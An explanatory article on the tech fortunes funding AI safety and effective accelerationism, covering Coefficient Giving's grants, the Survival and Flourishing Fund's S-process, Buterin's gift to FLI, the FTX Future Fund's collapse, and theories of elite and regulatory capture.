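# The tech fortunes behind AI safety and effective accelerationism

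## The two camps and the meaning of elite capture

Effective altruism and effective accelerationism are two movements, both strong in Silicon Valley, that disagree about how fast people should build artificial intelligence. Effective altruism (EA) tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money or a career. Many of its adherents fear that advanced AI could escape human control, and they support AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent the severe harm this could cause. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began online in 2022 and holds that technology, especially AI, should advance as fast as possible with little restraint. People who grew rich in technology pay for much of the work on both sides, and each side accuses the other of being the tool of an elite.

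### Effective altruism and AI risk

EA came out of moral philosophy. Peter Singer argued in a 1971 essay that people have as much duty to save a distant child as a nearby one, and around 2010 a group at Oxford that included the philosopher William MacAskill built a movement on this idea. Its members compared charities by how much good they did per dollar, which led them to causes such as malaria nets. They also advised talented graduates to take highly paid jobs and give the money away. The technology critic Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, objects that this advice can excuse almost any employer or luxury, as long as the person means to give later.

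Many effective altruists reasoned that if distance in space makes no moral difference, neither does distance in time, so a person born in a hundred years counts as much as one alive now. On this view, extinction is far worse than any other disaster because it also prevents all future lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average among the eight billion people now alive, and the figure has no obvious limit once their descendants are counted. A neighbouring circle, the "rationalists" around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had long argued that a machine more intelligent than people could end humanity unless researchers first learned to align it with human values. The two circles overlapped, and AI rose towards the top of EA's list of causes. The argument from future generations matters less today, since many safety researchers expect such machines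 within years and fear for people already alive.

The largest donors on this side are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. They have given more than $4 billion across all their causes since 2011, according to *Cari Tuna*, Coefficient Giving's profile of its chair. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large donor until the exchange collapsed in 2022.

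### Effective accelerationism

The name e/acc, a pun on EA, goes back to a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors published in May 2022. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. Verdon starts from the physicist Jeremy England's contested theory that matter tends to fall into forms, including living things, that use up available energy faster. He concludes that civilisation ought to use ever more energy, and that it needs capitalism and artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at any task) to do so. On this view, the real danger is delay. Supporters mostly consider the risk of extinction negligible, or expect free-market competition to contain it better than a government would.

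Many e/acc supporters leave out the physics. For *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds interviewed an engineer who sees building AI as in line with the will of the universe, but also an investor, Nick Davidov, for whom e/acc means only that more progress solves the problems progress causes. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who went looking for allies, told Dodds that the movement seemed to have no conferences, meetings or foundations. While EA has institutions that depend on grants, e/acc as such has hardly anything to fund, so its rich sympathisers spend on companies and politics instead. The most important are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is the largest institutional backer of the accelerationist side. Andreessen added "e/acc" to his social media profile, and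 in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 he wrote that deaths are a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but was held back.

Both labels fit loosely. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, have distanced themselves from EA, but Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) until 2023, according to GiveWell's *Former Members of the Board of Directors*. White adds that the vast majority of people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists. On the other side, after the 2024 American election, Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name, while Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, merely welcomed less red tape. Many donors to industry-friendly politics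 have never called themselves e/acc. It is safer to classify people by what they fund or promote than by what they call themselves. Here, "safety donors" are the wealthy people who fund AI safety, and "accelerationist investors" are the venture capitalists and founders who promote or pay for fast, lightly regulated AI.

### Elite capture

"Elite capture" is a term from development economics. From about 1990, many poor countries handed the distribution of benefits such as food aid and farm credit to elected local officials, who know which of their neighbours are needy. But these officials also have ties to local notables. *Decentralised targeting of transfer programmes* (Mookherjee, 2023) uses the term for an exchange in which landlords, chiefs or religious leaders supply campaign money or bribes, and officials steer benefits or privileges to them. Sometimes the notables act more directly.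 To keep wages low, landowners in the Indian state of Maharashtra discouraged poor villagers from taking up a government job guarantee.

*Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2000) models how money can lead to elite capture even where everyone has a vote. Two parties compete. Informed voters judge each party partly by what its policy would do for them, while campaign spending sways uninformed voters. Only the rich have a lobby, which contributes to a party according to its policy. A party that wants to win therefore gives each rich voter's welfare a weight of α + ℓχG, where α is the share of the rich who are informed, ℓ is the share of the rich who pay into the lobby, χ is the power of campaign spending to win votes, and G is the party's chance of winning. Each poor voter's welfare is weighted only by the share of the poor who are informed, which is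 smaller than α. The lobby's contributions add ℓχG to the weight of the rich, but this term is zero if every voter is informed, because campaign spending then has no one to sway.

The size of the effect therefore depends on the place, and field evidence supports this. Mookherjee reports capture by chiefs in Sierra Leone and by religious leaders in Pakistan, but finds it "quite limited" in Indonesia and West Bengal. In Maharashtra and Sierra Leone, villagers expressed more trust in their patrons where those patrons had more power, possibly because the villagers relied on them more in bad times. Gratitude among recipients in a grant-funded movement is likewise weak evidence that no capture has taken place.

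The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò applied the idea to social movements in the book *Elite Capture* (2022). According to the definition that The Raven's *Power to the People* takes from the book, elite capture happens when an advantaged few steer resources and institutions that could serve the many towards their own narrower ends. Nobody has to plan it. Táíwò told the interviewer Matene Toure that this is how social systems behave under extreme inequality, and that a movement's agenda can drift towards whatever matters to its best-placed members. Táíwò gave the example of his time as a graduate student, when he was angry about racism in course syllabuses but would have had much less to say about prisons or immigration law, because a university makes it easy to talk about syllabuses.

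Jacobin's *Did Elites Really Take Over Identity Politics?* (2022) asks whether identity politics, Táíwò's main case, belonged to elites all along, which would mean that nobody captured it. The same doubt applies to e/acc, which had billionaires among its supporters within about a year and a half of its first newsletter. If it serves investors, it may always have done so. The doubt also applies to EA, whose largest donors arrived when the movement was only a year or two old. According to EA Forum's *Cari Tuna*, Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, and Good Ventures made substantial grants to GiveWell's top-rated charities that December. The Raven objects instead that Táíwò blames "history" for building the rooms where people make decisions and says too little about who built them; in the case of AI money, those people can be named.

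### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a narrower idea, in which firms bend the rules or the regulators that exist to restrain them. Its standard source is the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase there.

Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for its benefit. A state can offer an industry four things: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is less attractive than it looks because it draws newcomers who claim a share of it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with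 such arrangements because each loses too little to make the subject worth studying, while the firms gain a great deal.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his thesis. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found them tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains. This pattern could reflect the railways' influence, but Carrigan and Coglianese mention another explanation. Long hauls may go with sparse population, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads, so the limits could have been sensible even if they also helped the railways.

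Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a stricter standard, under which an industry must, by its own intent and action, repeatedly push regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Profiting from a rule is not enough, since an industry may gain by luck or by mistake. They concede that this standard will miss some real cases, but think people far more often see capture where there is none. They also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and only strong capture justifies scrapping the rules.

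Both charges in the AI dispute fit this scheme. Carpenter and Moss allow that activists can also capture a regulator, if they value something such as safety more than the public does. Critics of the safety donors say much the same, and often add Stigler's point that strict rules keep out new firms. Critics of accelerationist investors accuse them of what Moss and Carpenter, in the same volume, call "corrosive capture", in which industry presses for less regulation. Moss and Carpenter think this is probably now considerably more common than industry pressing for more.

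### Giving as a form of power

None of this quite covers a donor who wants nothing in return. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that such a donor still owes the public a justification. In *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy*, a Stanford News interview about his book *Just Giving* (2018), Reich said that large philanthropy directs private wealth towards public influence, and that in a democracy the exercise of power deserves scrutiny before gratitude. Voters can't remove a foundation, and competitors can't put it out of business. More than 90 percent of American private foundations had no website. Taxpayers also pay part of the cost of a gift, and they pay a larger part when the donor is richer. A $1,000 gift costs a donor in a 40 percent tax bracket $600 and one in a 20 percent bracket $800.

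Reich does not want to abolish foundations. According to a summary of his book *Just Giving* by Stanford PACS, the research centre he co-directed, foundations can be justified by "discovery", meaning long-term innovation that helps a democracy to experiment. Early AI safety research seems to qualify, as an unusual subject with few other funders. Funding a campaign to pass or defeat a particular bill is harder to defend on that ground.

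Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), from a blog whose author sympathises with EA, replied with a parody that applies Reich's complaints to writing books, another "unaccountable, nontransparent, and perpetual exercise of power". The parody works because the description fits nearly every kind of influence. But donors, unlike most authors, may pay the salaries of the people best placed to contradict them.

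Reich's own position shows that rich backers do not by themselves prove capture. When *Just Giving* came out, Reich held a Stanford post named after Marc and Laura Andreessen, as university posts usually are after a gift. Reich also sat on the board of GiveWell, where Cari Tuna is a director, and Reich's (2019) resignation letter to that board called it a privilege to have watched effective altruism spread. Despite these ties to leading donors in both camps, Reich published a book criticizing the way such people give. One professor proves little about donors in general, and a broad critique harms them less than opposition to a bill they want. But a tie alone can't show whether a donor backed people for views they already held or changed their views by backing them.

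### Five tests

Telling them apart requires more than a list of donors. The arguments above suggest five tests, which apply in the same way to both camps.

*Concentration* refers to how few people fund a group. Unlike a group with ten thousand small donors, a group with two large donors cannot risk offending either of them.

*Interest* concerns whether the payers profit from the policies they fund. This is Stigler's point, and Carpenter and Moss add the caution that a financial stake gives payers a motive but doesn't prove that they acted on it.

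*Control* means that a donor decides what recipients say. A donor's veto over a publication would be strong evidence of it, as would a grant that ended after a publication the donor disliked. Táíwò's kind of capture is harder to detect. Researchers who notice which topics win grants don't need to be told what to study, so there are no written instructions for a journalist to find.

*Disclosure* means whether the public can see the money, which in the United States depends heavily on the legal vehicle. A private foundation must list its grants in a yearly tax return. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and recommends grants later, and the charity reports those grants as its own without saying whose account they came from. Neither vehicle may pay for election campaigns, but donors can use a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) group for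 that. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors. A 501(c)(4) group is a nonprofit that may do some political work without naming its donors. When a 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC, the public filing names the group but not the people who funded it.

*Independence* is the support that would remain if the money stopped. It comes from members who pay their own way, scholars who reached the same view while someone else paid them, and voters who have never heard of the donors. It is the hardest of the five to measure because the money seldom stops. The closest thing to an experiment is when a large donor suddenly stops giving, as Bankman-Fried did in November 2022.

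## How the safety donors give their money

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna probably pay for more AI safety work than all other private donors combined. Jaan Tallinn gives far less, through a system of competing advisers that Moskovitz has now joined. The two methods differ mainly in who chooses the recipients.

### From Facebook shares to a grant

The larger fortune began as shares in Facebook, which Moskovitz left in 2008 to start the software company Asana. Under American tax law, a donor who gives listed shares to a private foundation without selling them first pays no capital gains tax on their rise in value and can deduct their market price from taxable income, within limits. Good Ventures has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

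Coefficient Giving does the work that a foundation's staff would normally do. One of its grantmakers finds a promising group or reads a proposal, questions the people involved, judges what the money would achieve and recommends a sum. Good Ventures then pays. The foundation owns the money until it makes the grant, so Moskovitz and Tuna could refuse a recommendation. They also co-founded Coefficient, and Tuna chairs it.

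Tuna's own account suggests that the staff led the donors towards AI. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health, and that she came to feel the urgency of AI safety by watching the technology improve and trusting the colleagues closest to it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gives a similar account in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He spent most of his career there on global health and American policy, and at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Both are describing their own organisation, but their account is plausible because Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists took the subject seriously.

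Grants now get from proposal to payment much faster. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman will use it to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient says it is hurrying because AI that transforms society may be only a few years away and because grantees need time to grow before a possible wave of new donors arrives.

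When fewer people have to approve a grant, a researcher's prospects can depend on the opinion of two people. Berger also worries that a funder can come to believe it has all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. He still wants his staff to recruit founders and help create new organisations. Coefficient has since launched Project Tailwind to find such founders, and it thinks many of them now work at the leading AI companies. A funder that recruits a group's founder is likely to have more say in the group's plans than one that only responds to an application.

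### The size of the grants

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Technical safety is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend and on testing whether they do. Security includes protecting models from theft, and fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people.

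The grants have also become larger. In 2025 Coefficient spread $157 million of technical safety money over more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000. In 2026 it approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving will lead alignment research. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress. The three grants total almost $300 million, nearly as much as Coefficient committed to the whole field in 2025.

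These totals count pledges, so actual spending will rise more slowly. Epoch's grant averages about $23 million a year, which is still a large increase. Coefficient's support over the previous four years totaled less than half of the new grant, or under $9 million a year.

Small early grants may have given Coefficient Giving as much influence as its recent large ones, because AI safety is a small profession and the funder helped to decide who entered it. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that people connected with a Stanford student initiative were running as a side project. The programme became MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several a year with around 100 people each. Coefficient cites MATS's report that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security, and adds that they make up a meaningful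 part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. Berger discloses in the same letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly collects applications and organises advice for donors, who then make the grants. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn, given through another nonprofit, and it keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Such a fund can hide who gave what, but SFF publishes a list of its grants naming the donor of each.

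It allocates most of the money by a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". A round goes as follows.

1. An applicant first asks for a "speculation grant", a quick advance from one of a group of trusted people whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. A recommender can let in an applicant without one, but this is rare.
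2. A panel of "recommenders" studies the applications. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve that gives the value of one more dollar at each level of funding. In the 2021 version, a recommender set the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between.
3. The recommenders meet, argue about the cases where they differ, and revise their curves.
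4. The donor draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, to express how valuable it is to let that person direct one more dollar.
5. An algorithm turns the donor's curves into budgets. Simulated recommenders then take turns, each giving a small sum to whichever applicant that recommender thinks would make the best use of the next dollar, until the money runs out.
6. The donor may change the results. In the 2025 round, Tallinn could make "some final adjustments", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

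Suppose a donor has $300,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. The donor values the first dollar Ana directs at 8 points and the first dollar Ben directs at 6, and each value falls by 1 point for every $50,000 that recommender directs. Ana directs the first $100,000, which lowers the value of her next dollar to 6. The donor then values the two equally, so they split the remaining $200,000 evenly. In total, Ana directs $200,000 and Ben directs $100,000.

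Three groups have applied, and the recommenders value the first dollar to each as follows. Each value falls by 1 point for every $20,000 that group receives, no matter who directs the money.

| | Laboratory | Think tank | Summer school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 9 |

Ben gives all of his $100,000 to the summer school, because even after that he values its next dollar at 4, more than a first dollar to either of the others. Ana gives her first $80,000 to the laboratory, which lowers the value she places on its next dollar to 6, the same as for the think tank. She splits her remaining $120,000 evenly between those two. The laboratory ends with $140,000, the think tank with $60,000 and the summer school with $100,000.

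Ana thinks the summer school is nearly worthless, and a committee that required agreement would have turned it down. Under the S-process, one enthusiast with a budget can get it funded. This is meant to fund unusual projects that a cautious committee would reject, but it also removes a check on one person's bad judgement.

The donor's weights also greatly affect the size of grants. If the donor had valued Ben's first dollar at 4 instead of 6, Ben would have directed only $50,000, and the summer school would have lost half its grant even though nobody's opinion of it had changed.

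Applicants can gain by sounding ambitious. Ana's curve for the laboratory reaches zero at $200,000. If the laboratory persuades her that it could use $400,000, and she stretches the curve to match, its grant rises to about $187,000 and the think tank's shrinks to about $13,000, even though she values the laboratory's first dollar no more than before. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served as a recommender four times, accepts that people can game the system somewhat, but argues in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that they can't do it without being obvious and that honest play works well enough.

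The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, three of them anonymous. Six worked on a main track, three on a "Freedom" track about avoiding concentrations of authority, and three on a "Fairness" track about using AI to help the disempowered. SFF had expected the two smaller tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each. The Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the six on the main track, while the Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million. Either Tallinn's weights or the recommenders' curves could explain the gap. Either way, the choice of panel affected the amounts more than the planned budgets did.

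In the same round, SFF recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, $1.56 million of it through the Freedom track. Two of the main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. The 2021 rules allowed recommenders with a conflict of interest to answer questions about a group but not to fund it, although other recommenders could. SFF also gives some weight to consensus through a simulated thirteenth recommender, which averages everyone's curves. This simulated recommender supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the research group FAR AI, and nothing for MIRI.

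Each round takes six to eight months, although successful applicants usually receive their speculation grants within a month of approval. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 panel faced more than 200 applications, and that recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on them. That leaves less than nine minutes per application, before any meetings. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. Recommenders concentrate on the applicants they know or find promising, which probably helps groups that already have friends on the panel.

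Tallinn has handed over the detailed judgements but kept a say in who the recommenders are, how much money each may direct and what the final sums are. His published priorities guide the recommenders, though they may depart from them. SFF's managers also have some power. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, complains in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF's small board has been risk-averse and opinionated about which grants it allows.

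Habryka became a competitor in 2026, when he launched a platform that opens the S-process to any donor with at least about $50,000 to give (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Donors can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own or pick recipients themselves, and no donor can block another's grant. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if a donor with $10 million and another with $5 million both want a project to receive $90,000, they would pay $60,000 and $30,000.

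Evaluators on the platform receive 2 percent of the money they direct, so they earn more when donors entrust them with more. Mowshowitz, who praises the platform, signed up as an evaluator. The platform is new, but some of its money comes from established donors. Habryka's provisional list of donors for the first round, in *Lightcone Commons*, began with $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz.

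### SFF's totals and its second donor

The totals below come from SFF's announcements and combine each year's S-process rounds. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million organised by a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants.

| Year | Total, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 34.9 |
| 2026, main round only | 63.6 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that its rounds have usually met or exceeded their estimates. The latest totals are upper limits because since 2025 SFF has made some awards as matching pledges, which a group can collect only if it raises money elsewhere. These pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025. SFF introduced them partly to make its grantees less dependent on SFF.

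Most of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the 2025 round at about $29 million, with most of the rest going to biosecurity and a mix of smaller causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum where this tally appeared, received $117,000 in the same round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round was nearly twice as large in 2026 as in 2025, but Tallinn's giving hardly changed. The fund now names two donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz. If the amounts in its list follow the order of the names, about $34 million came from Tallinn, including some $9 million in matching pledges, and about $29 million came from Moskovitz. Nearly all the growth therefore came from Moskovitz, who already funded Coefficient. Tallinn contributed to all of the roughly 115 grants, and Moskovitz to about 70. The $807,000 grant to the Tarbell Center for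 AI Journalism, which Coefficient also funds, came from Tallinn alone.

Moskovitz's largest contribution in the round, about $3 million, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation. Another $480,000 went to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. By using SFF, Moskovitz has added a second group of people to judge grants, alongside Coefficient's staff. The field still depends on his money as much as before, but it depends less on the opinions of Coefficient's staff.

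### Buterin's gift and other donors

The largest single gift in the field came from cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Shiba Inu coins worth about $665 million on paper. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, had sent him about half the supply unasked. The gift was larger than Coefficient's AI safety commitments for 2024 and 2025 combined, and SFF's second round of 2020 had given FLI $370,000. Sums like this are hard to turn into dollars, however, because selling so much of a thinly traded coin drives down its price.

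Buterin's gift left almost every decision to the recipient. A group that depends on two- or three-year grants has to consider how its funder will judge its work at renewal. FLI got its money at once, so Buterin had no later payment to withhold. The gift also freed FLI from relying on other donors, which gave a few people on its board a freedom that hardly anyone else in the field has. If donors are judged by how little control they keep, this is the best way for a rich person to give, but it leaves nobody outside the recipient to correct mistakes.

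Other donors work through advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, which designs giving plans for rich people and runs its own funds. Longview directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave perhaps $30 million. Schmidt Sciences, funded by Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave about $10 million, mainly to academics. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was briefly among the biggest funders, until FTX collapsed. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could give around $250 million in 2026 to what it calls AI resilience. Some people would hesitate to count this as AI safety philanthropy, because the foundation's wealth depends on the value of an AI company.

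### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient supplied about 70 percent of AI safety philanthropy in 2025. This figure is an estimate, because no official body counts such giving. It is based on a total of roughly $500 million: $351 million from Coefficient, $60 million from Longview, $30 million from Macroscopic, $29 million for AI from SFF, and about $30 million from Schmidt Sciences and several smaller funds combined.

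Coefficient's true share could well be anywhere from three fifths to three quarters. Its description of its $351 million doesn't mention policy work, and a broader count of its AI grants gives about $400 million, which would raise its share to 73 percent. But the list leaves out FLI's own grants and gifts made privately. If these came to another $100 million, Coefficient's share would fall to 59 percent. Some funds also give money to one another, so a little money may be counted twice. Several of the figures for smaller funders are guesses based on public remarks, but they are too small to change the share much.

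Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Just over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before, so Moskovitz and Tuna supplied roughly four fifths of the total through Good Ventures. If they supplied the same share of Coefficient's AI money, they paid for about 56 percent of all AI safety philanthropy. Their share is probably higher, because the two joint funds that Tuna describes to Stanford PACS deal with lead poisoning and economic growth, which suggests that the other donors favor other causes. If none of the other donors' money went to AI, the couple's share would be the full 70 percent that came through Coefficient.

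Coefficient's share may fall in 2026 even as its spending triples. Longview's grants in the first half of the year suggest a full-year total of about $350 million, and Macroscopic plans to give $100 million. If these forecasts and the one for the OpenAI Foundation hold, the field will receive around $1.8 billion. Coefficient would supply about 55 percent of that, or a little over 60 percent if the OpenAI Foundation is excluded. These figures are extrapolations, and a few large grants more or fewer would change them substantially.

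An individual grantee can depend on one donor more heavily than the average grantee does. Epoch AI received $646,000 in SFF's 2026 round, which is less than 1 percent of the $68 million in new funding it received from Coefficient. Judging by the order of names in SFF's list, $542,000 of the SFF money also came from Moskovitz.

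## Sam Bankman-Fried's money and its collapse

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and within days AI safety lost one of its largest donors, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. He had been worth an estimated $24 billion. The groups he funded found out how much of their work would continue without his money.

### Earning to give

Bankman-Fried was studying physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when William MacAskill met him in 2012 and told him about EA's advice to earn money in order to give it away. He joined the trading firm Jane Street, gave away about half his salary, and left in 2017 to start his own, Alameda Research, with other effective altruists. Alameda first made money by buying bitcoin in the United States and selling it in Japan, where it cost more. In 2019 he opened FTX, where customers could trade digital coins and leave them on deposit.

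He also had an unusual view of risk. He reasoned that a donor should care mainly about the average outcome of a bet, because a second million dollars can buy about as many malaria nets as the first, even though it adds little to one person's comfort. Suppose someone repeatedly stakes everything on a 51 percent chance of doubling it. Each bet gains 2 percent on average, and ten in a row gain about 22 percent, but the chance of having anything left after ten is 1 in 840. When the economist Tyler Cowen put a bet of this kind to him in 2022, Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing. But a charity that has hired staff because of his promises still has to pay them if he loses.

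### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund in late February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million that year and up to $1 billion, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran it with a handful of staff, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser.

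The FTX Future Fund tried several methods at once to find out how to give away a lot of money quickly. One, described in its *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*, offered budgets to a first group of 21 part-time "regrantors", people outside the staff who could spend the fund's money on projects they knew about. By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. A regrantor sent in a recommendation, the staff checked it for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and a decision usually followed within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how well. It kept their names private to outsiders, which spared them from flattery and begging but meant that people seeking money didn't know whom to approach.

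An open call ran alongside this for three weeks. It drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 69, or about 4 percent. The staff also chose some large grants themselves. By early summer 2022, the rounded totals were as follows.

| Method | Grants | Total, $ million | For AI, $ million | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's own choices | 25 | 73 | 5 | 7% |
| Regrantors | 168 | 31 | 11 | 35% |
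| Open call | 69 | 27 | 5 | 19% |
| All | 262 | 132 | 20 | 15% |

AI received less than either biosecurity ($30 million) or building the EA movement ($34 million), although some of the movement money probably paid to train people who went on to work on AI. The regrantors gave AI a share of their grants five times as large as the staff did. This is some evidence that enthusiasm for AI safety came more from the community than from the donor's office, though the staff had chosen the regrantors.

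By September the fund had committed at least $160 million. ChainCatcher adds $50 million from regrantors to reach $210 million, but this may count their grants twice, since the earlier total included them.

### The political money

Bankman-Fried gave around $40 million in his own name in the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats. About $27 million of it went to Protect Our Future, a super PAC that said it backed candidates who would work to prevent pandemics. The super PAC spent the most on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate from the EA movement who had worked on AI governance at Oxford and was running for a new congressional seat in Oregon. It spent more than $10 million on him, an unusually large sum for a House primary and more than $700 for each of the roughly 13,000 votes he received. Flynn lost the Democratic nomination in May 2022 to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, by about 37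 percent to 18.

Alongside his philanthropic political activity, Bankman-Fried lobbied for a bill on cryptocurrency trading that rivals thought would favour FTX. Prosecutors said his political donations totalled more than $100 million, all taken from customers. Part of this giving was hidden from the public record. Two of his executives, Ryan Salame and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty to making political donations in their own names with the company's money, although American law required the true donor to be named.

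### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

FTX had let Alameda borrow customer deposits almost without limit. In early November 2022 a leaked balance sheet showed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a coin that FTX itself had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay because about $8 billion was missing.

The fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees, whom they could no longer pay, and gave an email address where they would try to answer questions in a personal capacity. Some university researchers never received the money the fund had promised, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy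 Institute's summary of Reuters reporting.

Researchers who had already been paid had reason to worry that they might have to return the money. When a company fails, its bankruptcy estate gathers its assets for creditors. American law allows the estate to recover many transfers made in the two years before the filing if the company was insolvent and received less than fair value in return. A donor receives nothing of equal value for a gift, so a charity can be required to return the money even if it suspected nothing and has spent it all.

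The largest known repayment by an EA charity came from Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Its British and American arms paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, puts the British arm's share at $4,246,503 in its *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which leaves about $22.5 million for the American arm. Some of the money came from other donors, who had agreed to this use of their gifts.

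Within weeks of FTX's collapse, the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to align advanced AI with human interests, announced that it would return a $1.25 million grant. Lightcone Infrastructure, Oliver Habryka's organisation, had received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it before the collapse. It offered the FTX estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate refused. Open Philanthropy declined to give Lightcone money for a settlement. The estate later demanded $5 million, which it claimed had helped buy Lightcone's conference venue in Berkeley, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*.

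### Conviction and appeals

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, equal to the losses the court found. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* breaks those losses down as more than $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

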